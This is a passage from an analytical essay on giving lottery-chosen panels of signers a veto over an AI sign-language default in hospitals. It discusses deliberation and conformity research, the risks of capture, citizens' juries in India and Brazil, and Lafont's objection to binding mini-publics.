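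But Karpowitz and colleagues relied mainly on panelists' own reports of disagreement, and did not compare the panel with a mixed one. Hammond, a co-author, directed one of the two centers behind the conference, so the evaluation was not independent. Seven of the 12 panelists had college degrees, so they may have argued more easily than most people in their position. The panelists also did not start with a strong shared identity, and Karpowitz and colleagues say a panel that did would have been a harder test.

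The most relevant limitation for a veto is that the panel faced only one yes-or-no question, whether governments should be involved in such networks at all, and quickly agreed on the answer. It reached its difficult compromises on open questions, where panelists could invent a middle option. A panel deciding whether to block the hospital default cannot add a compromise such as a free-or-discounted clause to its verdict.

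### Indigenous members in half the groups

A 2001 Australian Deliberative Poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians tried something between an enclave and a mixed group. It was the country's second national Deliberative Poll, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on Reconciliation in Australia*. The participants, 400 according to Participedia, met for three days in February in the Old Parliament House in Canberra.

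Indigenous people made up about 2.5% of the population, so a proportional sample of 400 would have included only ten. *Addressing Power Imbalances in Deliberation* (Obuobi, 2025) reports that the organizers recruited additional Indigenous people at random and placed them in half of the small groups, leaving the other half without any. Before the event, the organizers also held regional discussions among Indigenous people, which helped identify workable policies and write the poll questions.

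The organizers found greater differences in policy positions in the groups with Indigenous members than in those without. Obuobi takes this as evidence that having enough people with direct experience adds something to a discussion. He gives no figures, and his description could mean that opinions in those groups moved further or that their members disagreed more. Either effect would be useful, but it would be an effect on outsiders whose discussion affected people had joined. A panel of signers would need to know what happens when outsiders join its own discussion.

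The regional meetings are easier to copy. They let Indigenous people talk among themselves and influence the agenda without deciding the result. A panel with a veto gives affected people much more power and removes the later stage when they have to persuade other people.

### When the panel has to give a verdict

Some of these findings probably carry over to a panel with a veto. There is no sign that people need opponents in the room to learn facts, as long as someone supplies them. Moderators and rules seem to reduce polarization among like-minded people. People who share a position can disagree openly for three weekends and still produce something together.

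The small size of the opinion shifts is less likely to carry over to a veto panel. In the Finnish immigration experiment and the Deliberative Polls, participants recorded their own views and did not have to reach a joint decision. Luskin and colleagues note that having to decide jointly may change the effects of discussion. On a veto panel, each side has a reason to win over undecided members, and a panelist who holds out may keep everyone there longer.

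Conformity would most weaken a rule that requires a large majority. Suppose a third of the smaller side joins the larger one during discussion. A panel that starts 23 to 22 for blocking then ends 30 to 15, which is exactly two-thirds. If only 45% of the group wants to block, then without conformity a two-thirds rule should produce a mistaken veto in about 0.3% of draws. With this much conformity, it would do so in 25%, the same as a simple majority rule.

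A third may be too high. About a third of the restrictive participants in the mixed Finnish groups changed sides, but their groups started evenly balanced, so they were not giving in to a majority. Still, if many of the votes in a 30–15 verdict came from people who did not want to be the last to object, the verdict is weaker evidence of the group's view than it looks.

Under a simple-majority rule, the same conformity would not change the result, because the side that started ahead would still win. But the panel would be reporting its first impressions with more confidence, which would defeat the purpose of the hearings no matter how lopsided the vote was.

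Trying for agreement is not always harmful. Karpowitz and colleagues cite research on groups of friends, women and social equals, where requiring unanimity sometimes made people listen more carefully to the minority. Signers might benefit similarly if they regard each other as equals. A panel with a veto would be safer seeking agreement first and then voting in secret, so that a panelist who went along with the discussion could still vote against the group's view.

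### Who does the talking

Members of an affected group do not all have the same advantages. One signer may have a degree and sit on committees, while another left school early and rarely uses written English. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, 2017) reports an experiment in which 207 people discussed immigration. Participants with more resources tended to be more active in both like-minded and mixed groups, but those with fewer resources felt that the discussion was more equal in like-minded groups.

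Feeling equal is useful because people who feel at ease may come back on the second day, but it does not show that they had equal influence. Luskin and colleagues checked whether groups moved toward the opinions that their male, better-educated or richer members held at the start, and found that they did so slightly less than half the time. This is reassuring about opinions, but it comes from well-run events with confidential questionnaires, and confident speakers have more to gain when a panel must reach a joint verdict. Real panels have had trouble with unequal influence, as the woman on the British embryo-editing jury found when she argued for equality. The Malian organizers set up a separate commission for women to try to prevent it.

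The most thorough attempt to include people who find deliberation difficult is a Scottish citizens' jury of people with learning disabilities, evaluated in *Research Voices* (Scottish Learning Disabilities Observatory, 2021). The jury considered how people with learning disabilities could influence health research. The observatory ran it with Talking Mats, whose method lets people express opinions by placing picture symbols on a scale. The observatory calls the jury the first of its kind, though the team had consulted People First, an organization of people with learning disabilities, about a similar jury in 2011. Community groups helped recruit 12 adults from Glasgow, nine of whom formed the final jury.

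The jurors attended five preparatory workshops and chose their own question before the five days of hearings began. Eight expert witnesses adapted their presentations. Jurors had easy-to-read papers, photographs of the witnesses, and cards that meant "stop" or "I want to speak". An illustrator drew the main points as people talked, so that jurors who were afraid of forgetting could look back. The drawing also slowed the witnesses down, because anyone speaking too fast for the illustrator was almost certainly speaking too fast for the jury.

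The jury produced ten recommendations, and its members said they had become more confident and better informed. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the organizers wrote the evaluation and people with learning disabilities can find it hard to rate their own knowledge. The organizers also reported that some jurors found it hard to challenge each other. On the last day, a facilitator went from table to table questioning the draft recommendations, which three of the nine jurors disliked. One juror had approved every recommendation to avoid annoying anyone: "I just did thumbs up to all them". The organizers added a workshop to check whether the jury really agreed.

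That juror matters for a veto because one insincere thumbs-up, which does little harm in an advisory report, could decide a close binding vote. The facilitators also noticed that they could not reliably judge jurors' attention by appearance. One juror seemed to be asleep during parts of the testimony but asked thoughtful questions, and another took notes but later admitted to missing whole sections. A facilitator wrote that abstract ideas such as research would remain difficult for at least one juror whatever help the team offered.

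For a panel of signers, translating the hearings into BSL would be only the first step. Signers cannot read a slide while watching someone sign, so the organizers would need to build in pauses. Some panelists would be older or deafblind, use a regional dialect, or have learning disabilities. An engineer's explanation of error rates might take a day to prepare in a form they could all use. The Scottish witnesses also needed a lot of time to adapt their material. Without that preparation, the panel's best-educated members would end up explaining the evidence to everyone else, which would give them more influence than the lottery was meant to give them.

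### A panel and an association's board

The board of a national deaf association already knows the history that a panel has to learn in a few days. Its members can ask staff to check an engineer's claim before the next meeting. They have also practiced arguing with officials, so a confident doctor is less likely to intimidate them.

Association officers also usually start with a position. If the association has campaigned for years to put human interpreters first, an officer who is impressed by a demonstration of the new screen has to explain her change of mind to members, donors and colleagues. Because panelists don't have to explain a change of mind to anyone, a panel is better suited to finding out whether new evidence should change the group's view.

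The conditions for polarization arguably fit an organization's board better than a panel. The board's members share the identity the organization exists to represent, and they may meet for years. But a board often has to deal with ministers, hospital managers and companies who contradict it. The British Deaf Association's paper on AI signing lists gains as well as dangers, which suggests that the association is exposed to more than one view.

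Karpowitz and colleagues suggest testing whether forums like theirs are better at helping the least powerful discover their interests than movement organizations that have become hierarchical, single-issue and run by distant professionals. Their study does not compare the two, so any claim that panels deliberate better than boards is inferred from how each is set up.

A fixed position is also useful in negotiation. A board could accept the screen at night in exchange for guaranteed interpreters during the day, and could complain later if the hospital broke the deal. A panel that disbands after its verdict cannot make that trade. The panel's open-mindedness matters more in deciding whether to block one default, but I expect the board would do better at deciding what should replace it.

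### Ways to reduce the risk

The most obvious remedy is a balanced set of witnesses. For the hospital default, the panel would hear from both the patient who can finally understand her doctor at night and the one who lost her interpreter. Equal numbers of witnesses are not enough if one side sends a skilled speaker and the other a nervous one, so the organizers should check that each side's main arguments have reached the panel. They could also give panelists a short anonymous quiz halfway through. If a third of them wrongly believe the system stores video, someone can correct this before the vote and show everyone the evidence. The Finnish result on people who polarized without learning suggests that this would be worthwhile, though it rests on a small subgroup.

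Outsiders should also be able to testify, and some should join the discussion. The Australian design could be reversed, with a few hearing people joining the panel's small groups for half a day. These could include interpreters, night-shift nurses and members of the public who pay for the service. They would then leave, and only the signers would deliberate and vote. High-status outsiders may take over the small groups, which the enclave was meant to prevent. Letting the signers meet alone first would give them time to form their own questions.

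Separate sessions for subgroups protect people whom the rest of the panel might overlook. Deafblind signers, for example, could meet for an hour and report back. But these sessions can also polarize their members, as the full panel can, so the whole panel should hear and question their conclusions before anyone votes.

For ordinary small-group work, the organizers should mix opinions at each table. Suppose 30 panelists start out against the screen and 15 in favor, and the organizers divide them at random into five tables of nine. A little over half the time, at least one table will have no more than one supporter of the screen. If the organizers use an anonymous survey before the hearings to place three supporters at every table, nobody has to defend the screen alone. The survey must use code numbers, because a panelist who knows she was seated as a supporter may feel obliged to stay one.

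Facilitators can invite quiet members to speak, stop anyone from dominating, and ask for the best argument on the other side. In Scotland there was always at least one facilitator for every six jurors. The role of challenger seems worth keeping, but the Scottish organizers concluded that they should have introduced it in the early workshops so that jurors would be used to it. On a panel of signers, the facilitators should be fluent signers, because a facilitator who relies on an interpreter can more easily miss someone who is trying to join in. Few people will be both skilled facilitators and fluent signers, and those who are will have considerable influence over the discussion.

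## Who could capture the panel, and is it harder to capture than leaders?

A developer or a pressure group would find it hard to bribe a panel's members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. The staff who run the panel are an easier target, since they choose the evidence, the wording of the question and the people who lead the discussion. Interested parties capture leaders more slowly, through years of grants, meetings and appointments. A panel is harder to capture than leaders if somebody independent runs it, and probably easier if the developer does.

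### Why a lottery makes influence expensive

In Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing an elected legislature with 30 bodies of 300 randomly chosen citizens. Each body would deal with one subject, such as agriculture or transportation, and its members would serve for three years.

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025) summarizes Guerrero's argument that buying influence over politicians is a better investment than buying influence over randomly selected citizens. Paying a powerful politician can be worthwhile because the politician may shape many decisions over many years. A randomly selected citizen in Guerrero's system has one vote in 300 on a single subject and leaves after three years, so a company that won her over would soon have to win over her replacement.

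On this reasoning, a company has little to gain from courting members of a panel on the hospital default, because they serve for days and it has almost no time to cultivate them. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, think short service matters as much as the lottery itself. Athenian courts had between 501 and 1,501 jurors, drew lots again to assign jurors to courtrooms, and sat for one day. Owen and Smith also suspect that modern mini-publics have escaped serious interference partly because they have so little power. If they are right, the record of advisory juries is weak evidence that a panel with a veto would escape it too.

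Guerrero's critics doubt that the lottery prevents as much capture as he claims. A review of his book *Lottocracy* in Boston Review notes that a company could promise a well-paid job to a randomly chosen legislator just as it can to an elected one. Guerrero proposes rules against this, but the same rules might work for elected politicians. A lottery does remove the capture that comes from elections themselves. If that capture works mainly through campaign money, the argument applies only partly to a deaf association, whose officers don't run expensive campaigns but do need money for offices and staff.

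Slater also reports an objection from Lachlan Umbers, another critic of Guerrero. Even if buying influence over the citizens is a bad investment, it is still worthwhile to influence the experts who advise them. Wealthy interests could pay for favorable research and lobby people who have never dealt with a lobbyist before.

### Who teaches the panel?

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political scientist Samuel Bagg accepts much of the case for lotteries. Powerful interests can influence who wins an election or an appointment, tempt officials with later jobs, and rely on the blind spots that a political class shares. A lottery protects against all three. Bagg borrows the lottery theorist Peter Stone's explanation that any method that lets good reasons affect who gets a post also lets in bad ones, while a lottery excludes both.

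Bagg thinks most supporters of lotteries are wrong to want randomly selected citizens to write laws. The work is open-ended, and people with no experience of it would need long training. The trainers would decide which problems came first and which facts mattered, so lobbyists would target them and the facilitators. Professional regulators who depend on an industry for information often end up favoring it, and Bagg sees no reason why ordinary citizens would resist this influence better.

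One proposal would ask randomly chosen juries whether a particular official decision favored a private interest over the public. Lawmakers would define the standard in advance, jurors would answer yes or no, and an advocate would argue openly for each side. Jurors could learn enough in days, mostly from the two advocates, so nobody could steer them while claiming to be neutral.

A veto over an AI default has some of these features, since it concerns one concrete behavior and has a yes-or-no answer. But Bagg warns that a body which only approves or rejects laws still has an open-ended task, because it has to judge how each law fits with everything else. "Should the on-screen signer stay on by default?" is similarly open-ended. A sensible answer depends on what interpreters cost, what hospitals will do with the savings and how quickly the machine is improving, and the panelists will learn most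 of this from people with an interest in the result.

The organizers could leave much less room for steering by asking only whether hospitals have booked fewer interpreters since the default arrived, with the national association arguing that they have and the developer that they haven't. But bookings might have fallen while patients at small hospitals gained an interpreter at night, and the narrower question could miss that gain. It would also be more technical, and citizens' juries handle technical questions less well. It seems better to keep the broad question and copy Bagg's open advocates.

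Bagg's biggest worry about his own proposal is that any new body with a veto can obstruct useful reforms. That gives anyone who benefited from the old arrangement a reason to try to capture a panel of signers, since they would only have to succeed once to get that arrangement back.

### Two juries of Indian farmers

In 2000 the charity ActionAid India brought 14 small farmers, eight of them women, to a farm in the southern state of Karnataka to hear evidence about genetically modified crops. Pimbert, Wakeford and Satheesh (2001) report that the farmers came from a range of incomes, social groups and farming traditions, but do not mention a lottery. Monsanto, research institutes, government agencies and farmers' unions took part, and a panel of interested parties checked that the proceedings were fair. After three or four days the jurors voted by secret ballot on whether they would sow the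 new commercial seeds in their own fields. Nine said no, four said yes, and one spoiled the ballot.

That question was clear, but the answer would be a poor basis for a veto, because a farmer who won't plant a seed herself may not want to stop her neighbor from planting it. A veto would have taken the choice away from the four who said yes.

Tom Wakeford had coordinated the Karnataka jury and Michel Pimbert had evaluated it. In 2001 they joined three Indian organizations in running a more ambitious jury in Andhra Pradesh, which they called Prajateerpu, or "people's verdict". The state government planned, under Vision 2020, to merge small farms, mechanize agriculture and reduce the share of people living off the land from 70% to 40%. The World Bank and DFID, Britain's aid ministry at the time, supported the plan.

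According to Pimbert and Wakeford's *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (2003), researchers at the University of Hyderabad, one of the organizing bodies, found jurors by asking community workers for names and following those contacts to other farmers. The researchers wanted poor farmers who were open-minded, likely to speak well, and not close to any party or campaigning organization. The final jury had 18 farmers and one woman from a town. Fourteen of the 19 were women, and nearly all came from low castes or indigenous groups. The publisher's summary of *PLA Notes 46*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), where Pimbert worked, describes the jurors as hand picked.

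The jurors watched a half-hour video about each of three futures: Vision 2020, organic crops for export, and local self-reliance. They questioned 13 witnesses, including state officials and a Syngenta representative. In their verdict, they rejected GM crops, contract farming, the merging of farms and the planned move off the land, and said they wanted self-reliance and community control over resources.

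Critics said that the organizers had favored this answer. *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (Wakeford and Pimbert, 2004) reports that participants in an online debate complained about the selection of jurors, bias in the videos and the organizers' lack of independence, and that some dismissed the report as campaign material. Researchers who had not attended later wrote that several witnesses had called the process "rigged". Kuruganti, Pimbert and Wakeford reply in *The people's vision* that only one witness complained, a very rich farmer who thought the jury had too many poor people on it. All three helped run the event, Kuruganti as a facilitator.

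There is some evidence for the charge. One of the organizing bodies was a coalition of 140 non-governmental organizations working for sustainable agriculture, and the recruiters contacted it when looking for jurors. Wakeford sent daily reports to a website that campaigns against GM crops. Before the hearings began, the website had published GMWatch's *Indian Farmers Vs Globalised Capital*, and Wakeford's (2001) report on the first day, in *Indian jury update*, has the same headline. The website may have written the headline, but a company would have had reason to doubt that the hearing was neutral. One of the event's overseers thought the videos were "a bit of a caricature at times", but that they worked.

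The organizers have a reasonable defense. A retired Supreme Court judge led the oversight panel, which was satisfied with the process. Syngenta's witness and a senior state agriculture official spoke well of the event. One of the three facilitators worked for a state government program. Jurors had about as much time to question witnesses as the witnesses had to speak, and the organizers kept 26 videotapes that anyone could check. Kuruganti and colleagues add that a manipulated jury would have chosen one of the three futures, but this one wrote its own. That argument is less persuasive because what the jury wrote closely resembles the third video.

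In *Reflections on the e-forum on participatory processes for policy change*, Pimbert and Wakeford (2003) admit mistakes, including two places where their report made a claim or implied a motive without giving all the evidence. They also reject objectivity as a test of research that, like theirs, deliberately combines facts with values. That may be fine for advice, which readers can discount, but a veto binds people who don't share the organizers' values, and they can fairly ask for a stricter test.

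None of this proves that anyone manipulated the jury. Vision 2020 might have moved 25 to 30 million people off the land, and a jury of poor farmers would probably have rejected it whoever ran the hearings. It is less certain that the jury would have reached the same verdict on GM crops under different organizers. In Karnataka, four of 14 farmers said in a secret ballot that they would sow GM seed. In Andhra Pradesh, the facilitators were short of time and encouraged recommendations that most jurors could accept. That jury may have included a similar minority, which this method would have hidden.

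### From the definition of the group to the published verdict

An attacker can capture the panel before the lottery by controlling who counts as a member of the group. A developer that expected signers to block its default could define the affected group as everyone with hearing loss. Signers are such a small part of that population that roughly four out of five panels of 45 would include none. The national association might want a definition that is too narrow, such as one that leaves out people who learned to sign as adults. The best protection is to settle the definition before any dispute and let an outside body rule on objections.

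A small pool is easy to pack. Suppose 450 signers volunteer, 55% of whom want to block the default, and the manufacturer then persuades 100 satisfied users to volunteer too. Support for blocking falls to 45%, and the chance that a fairly drawn panel of 45 blocks the default falls from 75% to 25%. An association could shift the pool the other way just by urging its members to sign up, and might not think of this as manipulation. Hostile outsiders could also try to get in, though a short conversation in BSL would catch most of them. Single-use invitation codes would restrict volunteering to people on the original list, and the cap on seats for each recruitment route would limit the damage elsewhere.

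The draw for a 2001 jury on GM crops in the Brazilian city of Belém would have been difficult to rig. Six associations handed over complete membership lists, and the organizers drew names in public in front of the press. This account comes from Adriano Campolina of ActionAid, which helped to run the event, in a note printed with the article by Pimbert and colleagues. But the organizers, who included a landless workers' movement, had chosen the six associations, which included landless settlements. The seven jurors voted unanimously against GM crops on all five questions.

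The Belém jury also had a good safeguard against slanted questions, since advocates for and against GM crops agreed on the text before the hearing. But one question still asked whether there was enough evidence that GM crops do not threaten the environment, which a juror with mild doubts has to answer no. For the hospital panel, the developer might ask whether deaf patients should lose access to AI signing, and the association might ask whether hospitals may replace interpreters with machines. If both have to approve the wording, neither question will be accepted. The developer and the association should also agree on what happens if panelists are unsure. A developer that decides which AI behaviors go to a panel could keep its most doubtful defaults away. Bagg would let outsiders set the agenda by bringing specific complaints.

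The developer's best chance to capture the panel is probably through the evidence, because it may be the only party with the data. It knows how often the signer misreads drug names and which dialects it handles badly, but it can show the panel only its best figures, and panelists can't ask about tests they have never heard of. A university team could test the system independently on recorded consultations, and the panel could treat any figure the developer withholds as unfavorable. All witnesses should say who funds them, which partly answers Umbers's worry about bought experts. Each side should also choose some of the witnesses, although an invited party may refuse to come, as happened in Mali. DFID, the World Bank and an international trade body stayed away from Prajateerpu, and the organizers concede that the jurors may have heard weaker arguments for some of the futures as a result.

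Panel members chosen by lottery have no career in the role to protect, but facilitators do, and those who hope to run the next panel have a reason to please whoever hires them. The few facilitators who are fluent in sign language may well have worked for the national association. Each side should be able to reject a facilitator, and outsiders should watch the sessions.

The outsiders need to be independent as well. Prajateerpu had five overseers. Three appear to have come from organizations that the recruiters had contacted while looking for jurors, and a fourth worked for ActionAid India, which also employed one of the facilitators. These overseers may have judged the event fairly, but their judgment would not convince a critic.

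Paying for the panel gives the developer another way to influence it, even if the developer never mentions the verdict, because the organizer will want to be hired again. Pimbert and Wakeford recommend several funders with conflicting interests. In practice, the Dutch government's aid agency paid 65% of Prajateerpu's costs and the Rockefeller Foundation 30%, and an official from the Dutch embassy was one of the overseers. For AI, it would be safer to charge all developers a levy and put it in a common fund before anyone draws a panel, so that no developer could withdraw its money after losing.

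Pressure can continue after the vote. In March 2002 the organizers launched the Prajateerpu report in the British Parliament, with a juror present. DFID's head in India complained to the two British institutes involved, IIED and the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), that the report contained "gross misinformation". IDS removed the report from its bookshop and online store, and the directors of both institutes attached a disclaimer to electronic copies. According to Kuruganti and colleagues, one of the two main authors was suspended and the other disciplined, until a union, board members and former directors intervened and the institutes backed down. This account comes from the people under attack, and the institutes would no doubt tell it differently. DFID could not have changed the jurors' minds by then, so it put pressure on the people publishing their verdict.

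A veto is harder to rewrite than a long list of recommendations because it is only a yes or a no. The panel should still approve its own statement of reasons and release it with the vote count on the last day, before any sponsor has read it.

### Bribes, harassment and job offers

Bagg thinks cash bribes and threats are easier to police than the subtle incentives that work on career officials. But bribes or threats would need to reach only a few panelists. If the manufacturer bought three votes that would have gone to blocking, the chance that a panel of 45 fails to block by simple majority would rise from 25% to about 59% in a group that is 55% in favor of blocking. A high threshold also favors the default of not blocking. Under a two-thirds rule, the same three votes would cut the chance of a veto from 75% to 38% in a group that is 70% in favor.

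A secret ballot makes bribery much less attractive because the buyer can't check how the panelist voted. Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) points out that a secret ballot helps less if the discussions are public, since a lobbyist can still reward panelists for what they say. The discussions should therefore be private until the vote, but the testimony can be public.

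Job offers are harder to prevent, because a company could hire a helpful panelist as a "community adviser" a year later without having promised anything. Panelists could agree not to take money from any interested party for a few years, but this would be a real sacrifice for a signer who works in one of the few industries that seek out signers.

Trial courts protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and laws against tampering, and in extreme cases they isolate the jury. Owen and Smith suggest that courts rarely need the strongest measures because having them available deters tampering. A company's panel would probably fall outside jury-tampering laws, so it would need legislation or contracts with penalties.

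Harassment is the bigger danger for a small group. A panelist who voted to keep the machine might face people at her deaf club who think she betrayed them, and one who voted against it might face people angry at losing a service they used. The Prajateerpu organizers published only the jurors' first names and districts to protect their privacy, but their article also has a table of each juror's caste, family size, landholding and livestock, which neighbors could probably use to identify them.

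For signers, privacy also conflicts with a full recording, which is the best protection against steering. Organizers can disguise a voice in a sound recording, but blurring a signer's face removes part of the grammar. They could publish the testimony and lock up the recording of the deliberations, which only an inspector could open after a complaint. Keeping names secret also prevents the group from questioning the panelists.

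### How outsiders influence leaders

The disputes over the Prajateerpu report also illustrate how funding can influence an established organization. DFID provided between 60% and 70% of IDS's income from 2000 to 2002, and on average about 18% of IIED's. IDS stopped selling the report and kept the disclaimer. IIED kept the report on its website despite a written request from DFID to remove it, and dropped the disclaimer after several months. As one would expect, the institute that depended more on DFID did more to distance itself from the report. But two institutes are too few to prove anything, and some of IIED's main programs depended on DFID for half their money. A deaf charity that got most of its income from one hospital software company would be in a position like that of IDS, even if the company never said anything.

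Access can work in the same way. The committee of deaf organizations that advises Google on its sign language models has a say in products that millions of people may use. There is no sign that it has held back criticism, and its influence benefits deaf people. But if its members also had a veto, each time they used it they might lose some of the goodwill that lets them influence the next model. A panel of 45 strangers would not face this risk, because they have no relationship with the company to protect.

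Governments can offer leaders seats on official bodies, and companies can offer them jobs when they step down. Bagg describes how officials also come to see problems the way the people around them do, without anyone intending it. An officer who has met the same hospital managers every month for ten years may sincerely believe the managers' budget leaves them no choice.

These long relationships also make leaders harder to fool, because leaders remember past promises and have staff to check new ones. A charity's accounts may list its donors, so members have some chance of spotting a donor's influence and voting the officers out. Panelists, by contrast, may never notice if a facilitator slants their discussion a little.

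### Harder to capture by whom, and when?

| Attacker | Best way to influence a panel | Best way to influence leaders | Harder to capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Running the process or supplying all the evidence | Grants, advisory seats, later jobs | Panel, if somebody independent runs it |
| Government | Pressure on whoever runs the panel or publishes its verdict | Funding and official appointments | Panel until the vote, leaders afterwards |
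| Advocacy organization | Filling the pool, supplying facilitators | Winning office or campaigning among members | Panel, if invitations have codes |
| Hostile outsiders | False volunteers, harassment of members | Public campaigns against officers | Leaders |

The ratings are judgments, since nobody has observed an attempt to capture a lottery-chosen panel with a binding veto. They depend mostly on the stage of the process. Before the draw, the panel is harder to capture because nobody knows who its members will be, while the leaders' names are on the association's website. During the hearings, leaders are harder to capture because they already know the subject. After the verdict, an association can object if a company misquotes it, but panelists may stay silent to keep their service private.

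Someone who wants to influence 20 successive panels by bribery has to pay new members each time, but a developer that controls the organizer can influence all 20. A captured association board might also make 20 bad decisions, though the association's members could replace the board in the meantime.

A developer that wants to show good faith should therefore let somebody else run the panel. It could also pay for the national association to argue its case to the panelists, through a fund the developer doesn't control. The association's officers would quickly notice a misleading error rate, and the panelists could allow for the officers' bias because they would be there openly as advocates.

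## Why should the group, or anyone else, accept the panel's verdict?

A signer has good reason to accept the panel's verdict if signers mostly want the same things and disagree mainly about facts. If they are split on what they want, she has much less reason, because the panel's majority may not share her view and nobody can vote them out. Hearing people can't be chosen for the panel, so their best reason to accept its verdict is that the AI's default behavior mainly affects signers. Surveys suggest that people like lottery-chosen bodies as advisers and are slightly less supportive of binding ones. There seems to be no published survey about a veto held by one group.

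### The patient and the taxpayer

Suppose the panel votes 28 to 17 to block the on-screen signer, so the patient at the small hospital loses it. The lottery might have picked her, and the panelists know how it feels to sit through a consultation they can't follow, but 28 strangers have still overruled her about her own medical care.

A hearing taxpayer in the same town could not have been chosen for the panel, but his taxes help pay for the extra interpreters. His loss is small, but other vetoes could harm outsiders more. If a panel of people who use illegal drugs blocked an assistant's rule about drug doses, the veto would also affect parents who ask how much paracetamol to give a child.

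The patient wants to know why these signers may speak for her, and the taxpayer wants to know why they may decide at his expense. A good answer to one might not satisfy the other.

### Lafont's objection, step by step

Cristina Lafont's argument against binding mini-publics concerns people in the patient's position. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) starts from the premise that people govern themselves only if they can endorse the rules that bind them as their own, which requires reasons they can accept. Without such reasons, even a sensible rule merely coerces them. Supporters of a binding panel must therefore give everyone who wasn't on it a reason to accept the verdict, and Lafont considers two.

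One reason to accept the panel's verdict is that the panel has heard the evidence and so might decide better than other people. Lafont replies that this is no reason to choose its members by lot. Experts would probably do better on a complicated question, and so might a panel that added foreigners or left out people with a bias. If only the quality of the decision matters, it is also hard to explain why ordinary people should vote on anything. For the hospital default, judging by quality alone would favor a committee of doctors, interpreters and association officers over 45 randomly chosen signers.

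The patient might instead trust the panelists because they are like her. Lafont accepts that panelists are ordinary people who probably have no hidden agenda. But the patient also needs to believe that they share her interests and values, so that she would have voted as they did. The 17 panelists who wanted to keep the screen heard the same witnesses and deliberated as long as the other 28. The patient can't tell from the result which side she would have joined.

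If the panel publishes its reasons, a group member who did not serve on it can read them and see whether she agrees. But Lafont points out that she is then trusting her own judgment rather than the panel's. If she disagrees, she has learned that the panel's majority is not like her.

People can accept a representative's decisions because they chose someone who shares their views, or because they can remove that person at the next election. A patient who disagrees with the panel's verdict did not choose the panelists, and she cannot remove them because their service ends after the vote.

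The hearings add to the problem, because panelists who change their minds no longer hold the views that made the panel resemble the group. Lafont thinks a panel that then claimed to speak for the people would be usurping their voice. She concludes that a panel whose decisions are binding asks everyone else to defer to it blindly.

Lafont also thinks that decisions made this way are fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where mild prison sentences work well until an offender who received one commits a horrific crime, and politicians win votes by demanding harsher sentences. Pettit would put sentencing under a commission that includes some ordinary citizens. Lafont replies that voters would remain as easy to stir up as before. By contrast, most Europeans firmly oppose the death penalty, and she doubts that any campaign could bring it back. Similarly, if 45 signers learn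 why the screen is a bad default and the other 87,000 do not, one impressive demonstration could turn the group against its own veto.

### Replies to Lafont

Shao Ming Lee defends binding mini-publics against Lafont, arguing that their members remain ordinary and accountable, and so keep a democratic connection to everyone else. This might work among signers, because Deaf communities are small and a panelist who goes back to her deaf club will probably have to explain her vote. But if the organizers keep her name secret to protect her from harassment, nobody at the club can hold her to account.

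Lee also accuses Lafont of a double standard because she supports judicial review, in which judges can strike down laws. In many countries the public can neither choose nor remove those judges. Lafont does accept that a binding mini-public might share power with an institution such as a court, which for good reasons does not answer directly to voters, without making the whole system less democratic.

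In the hospital case, the best reply seems to be that an AI developer doesn't answer directly to voters either. Lafont compares a binding panel with a public that decides for itself, but without a veto, the developer's product team decides the hospital default. The patient who is uneasy about deferring to 45 signers already defers to that team, and the veto gives part of its power to people who at least share her situation. But this reply doesn't show that a panel is better than other ways of giving signers a say. A ballot would not require the patient to defer to a panel, and an association's members can vote its officers out.

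Other defenders think people have good grounds for deferring. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) describes the view that mini-publics deserve trust because their members can weigh a proposal without fixed party loyalties or vested interests. This argument is weaker for a panel of signers, since the organizers recruited them because they have an interest.

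### Does the objection get weaker inside one group?

Lafont thinks that trusting people who are like you makes sense on a smaller scale. Somebody who shares Oxfam's aims can trust its recommendations on poverty, though she can't also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce. Her trust is reasonable because she and Oxfam share an outlook. Signers share a situation, but they may not agree about the screen.

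The patient can roughly estimate how likely the panel is to reach the verdict she would have reached. Suppose 55% of signers would favor blocking the default after hearing the evidence, and she has no idea which side she would be on. A perfectly drawn panel of 45 sides with the majority 75% of the time, so the chance that its verdict matches hers is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45, or about 53%. The chance is 70% in a group split 70 to 30 and 90% in one split 90 to 10. A bigger panel hardly helps in the 55–45 group, because even if every signer attended the hearings and voted, her chance would be only 55%.

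Lafont's objection is therefore much weaker for a united group, but for an evenly divided group it is about as strong as it is for a nation. The patient can get some idea of how united her group is from the vote count. A secret vote of 40 to 5 suggests that she would probably have agreed with the panel, while a vote of 24 to 21 is almost no evidence either way.

Lafont wants the people bound by a decision to be persuaded of it, which is also easier when the group is small. Reaching 87,000 signers through signed videos and meetings at deaf clubs would be hard, but much easier than persuading a country. Panelists willing to give up their privacy could help, as the Malian jurors did when they defended their verdict in public.

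### People who could not have been drawn

None of this gives the taxpayer a reason to accept the verdict, because nobody claims that the panel is like him. He can't regard it as impartial either, because every member has a stake. Lafont notes that courts exclude jurors who are likely to be biased and don't try to mirror the population.

The best reason to offer him is that the default mostly affects signers, and a majority who barely notice it would otherwise decide. This reason gets weaker as his stake grows. It works fairly well for the hospital default but badly for drug doses, where parents could reasonably demand a say. It also gives him no grounds to think the verdict is correct.

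Lafont suggests a different way for a minority to win people over. If an advisory mini-public drawn from the whole population adopts the minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can tell everyone else that a sample of people like them changed their minds. If a mostly hearing jury considered both sides and agreed with the signers, the taxpayer would have better evidence than the signers' own vote.

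In 2016, a South Australian citizens' jury rejected a plan to store nuclear waste from abroad. The jurors came from the general public, but they gave weight to another group's consent. According to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016), their report raised objections about the plan's economics, trust, safety, and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. We cannot tell from the vote how many jurors would have rejected the plan over the lack of consent alone.

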